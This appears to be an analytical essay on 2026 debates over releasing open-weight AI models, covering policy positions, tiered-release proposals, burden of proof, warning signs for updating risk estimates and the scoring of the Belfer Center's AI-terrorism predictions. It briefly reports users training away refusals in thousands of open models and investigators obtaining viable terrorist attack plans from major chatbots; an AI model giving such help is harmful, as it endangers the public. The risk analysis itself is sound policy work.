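### Positions on open weights in 2026

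The companies behind the open letter of July 2026 also argued that criminals will get open models whatever the law says. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander lists Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Intel, Amazon, Meta, Hugging Face and over a hundred others as supporters. He adds the political argument that people who depend on a few companies for AI must live by those companies' rules. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models, but that doesn't make their argument wrong.

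Anthropic didn't sign, but said it supported "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". Alexander calls this ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Anthropic's condition would soon exclude all the leading models if "dangerous" means any ability that would help an attacker, but it would allow many releases if the word means an ability that adds significantly to what attackers already have.

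Alexander is neutral about open weights. He expects them to become unsustainable eventually, but thinks that campaigning for an early ban would use up political goodwill and fail. He argues that governments respond strongly to disasters after ignoring warnings, so a first, limited disaster will bring restrictions. In his view, AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times more effective, and somebody will probably be caught using it at the earlier stage.

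Alexander concedes that biological attacks might be too rare, and AI progress too fast, for this to work. The database Righetti cited records about 0.4 cases a year of people pursuing biological agents. At that rate, if AI went from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it by 1,000 in one year, there would be a 67% chance of no recorded attempt in that year. Even if AI also doubled the number of attempts, as Alexander thinks likely, the chance would be 45%. His argument is much stronger for hacking, which happens every day. For either danger, a ban would stop later releases but wouldn't remove the model that caused the disaster.

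Proposals for tiered release would set conditions in advance. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open their models only as far as they can demonstrate safety, with government safety institutes leading the work on thresholds and tests. They point out that one company can now freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Tse and colleagues propose three zones, in which a developer may publish a green model's weights in full, should release a yellow model in stages or only to approved users, and should suspend the release of a red model. If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, only measures outside the model are still available to limit harm.

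Much of the disagreement is about who has the burden of proof, which often decides the outcome when estimates are this wide. The model discussed above has a 31% chance of exceeding the limit, so neither its developer nor its critics can show with 95% confidence which side of the limit the risk is on. A rule that requires proof of safety would therefore block the release, while a rule that requires proof of danger would allow it.

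The burden of proof should probably depend on whether the developer can reverse its decision. A provider can reasonably launch a hosted service with weaker proof of safety, because it can correct a mistake later. A developer releasing open weights should have to provide stronger proof, at least when the model is clearly more capable than those already available. If equally capable open models already exist, demanding strong proof would delay the benefits and prevent little harm.

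### Signs that should change the estimate

A new estimate is still useful after publication because it can affect the developer's next release, government spending on defences and the warnings companies receive.

The strength of a sign depends on how much more likely it is if the release was dangerous than if it wasn't. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a release was dangerous at 20%. A sign that is three times as likely in the dangerous case raises that estimate to 43%. If the sign is equally likely in both cases, the estimate should stay at 20%, however alarming the sign looks. For example, Casper told the Harvard Gazette that anyone can find 15,000 models on Hugging Face whose users have trained away their refusals. That number shouldn't raise an estimate that already assumed such copies would appear.

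More informative signs include:

| Sign | What it should change | Who is likely to see it first |
|---|---|---|
| A retrained copy beats the developer's own worst-case test | Chance of success | Independent testers and hosting sites |
| Misuse of a similar closed model increases | Number of attempts | That model's provider |
| Defenders stop more attackers at a late step | Number of attempts and chance of success | Security companies and victims |
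| Investigators find that a suspect used the model | Number of attempts | Police and intelligence agencies |
| Another developer publishes an equally capable model | Added risk of the earlier release from then on | Anyone |
| A war or insurgency spreads | Attempts, success and severity | Anyone |

The developer can see these signs no better than outsiders can, unless it also runs the similar closed model. Tse and colleagues recommend shared systems for early warnings and incidents, but say such indirect evidence can't fully replace what a provider would see. Police and intelligence agencies may keep what they know secret, so public estimates could lag well behind private ones.

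Evidence of misuse can emerge years after the misuse begins. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, describes interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. They said the group had used major AI systems since 2023 to make its weapons more effective, learn from failed attacks and improve its security. Juelich conducted the interviews in 2025 and 2026, two years or more after the use began. None of the cases had led to the kind of mass-casualty attack that AI safety experts warn about. The interviews should raise an estimate of how many violent groups will try to use AI, but they are much weaker evidence about whether those groups could cause an epidemic.

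Juelich also reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. This raises the estimate of total risk, because more attackers can get help than people may have assumed. But it could lower the estimate of the marginal risk of open weights, because attackers who can already get help from closed models gain less from an open one.

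An analyst should revise the estimate when conditions unrelated to AI models change, even if the model and its test scores stay the same. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that more conflict outside the great powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. It finds that the clearest effect is on the chance that attacks succeed, and that increases in their number and severity are less certain. If a war doubles the number of attackers both with and without the release, it also roughly doubles the harm that the release adds.

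Before the release, analysts should write down which signs they will look for and roughly how far each would move the estimate. Otherwise they could easily explain away an unwelcome sign afterwards. The list should also include signs of safety, such as a repeated laboratory trial in which novices gain nothing from the model. Years without a disaster should lower the estimate only slightly if that kind of disaster is rare, as the calculations on base rates showed.

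### Scoring the Belfer Center's predictions

In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, in which Casper, Kamachee and colleagues imagine that such an attack has happened and ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments made it possible. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur.

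Casper defines a major event as terrorism that exceeds the levels of death, injury or damage he cites from laws on advanced AI. People can check those numbers fairly easily, but it will be harder to agree on whether AI enabled the attack. Koessler and colleagues suggest the legal test of whether the harm would have occurred without the model. Under that test, an attack would not count as AI-enabled if the attacker used a chatbot only to translate a message, but many real cases will be less clear. An independent panel should settle the rules for judging these cases before an attack happens.

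Predictions about how an attack will happen can't be scored until one occurs. Five years without an attack would be slight evidence against the view that one was imminent, but wouldn't confirm or refute these predictions. A single attack may settle all nine at once. If so, nine correct answers would be much weaker evidence than nine correct predictions about separate attacks, because the answers are probably related.

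Casper expects the attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. The prediction is safe because it excludes only well-protected closed models. Suppose Casper gives it a 95% chance and a sceptic gives it 80%. The evidence would then favour Casper by only 1.2 to 1 if the prediction came true, and the sceptic by 4 to 1 if it failed. Separate probabilities for open models and poorly protected closed ones would make the prediction more informative. Somebody should also rate the safeguards of the leading closed models now, because any model used in an attack will look poorly protected afterwards.

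In the interview, Casper also made a forecast that can be checked much sooner. He said open models stay about six months behind closed ones, so one might match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol "by around Christmas" 2026. A judge scoring this forecast has to choose the tests and decide how close counts as a match. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came within six working attacks of the older Mythos Preview on one benchmark, but open models have tended to do worse in long attacks on simulated networks. A judge could therefore call the forecast correct based on the benchmark alone but wrong based on the simulated attacks.
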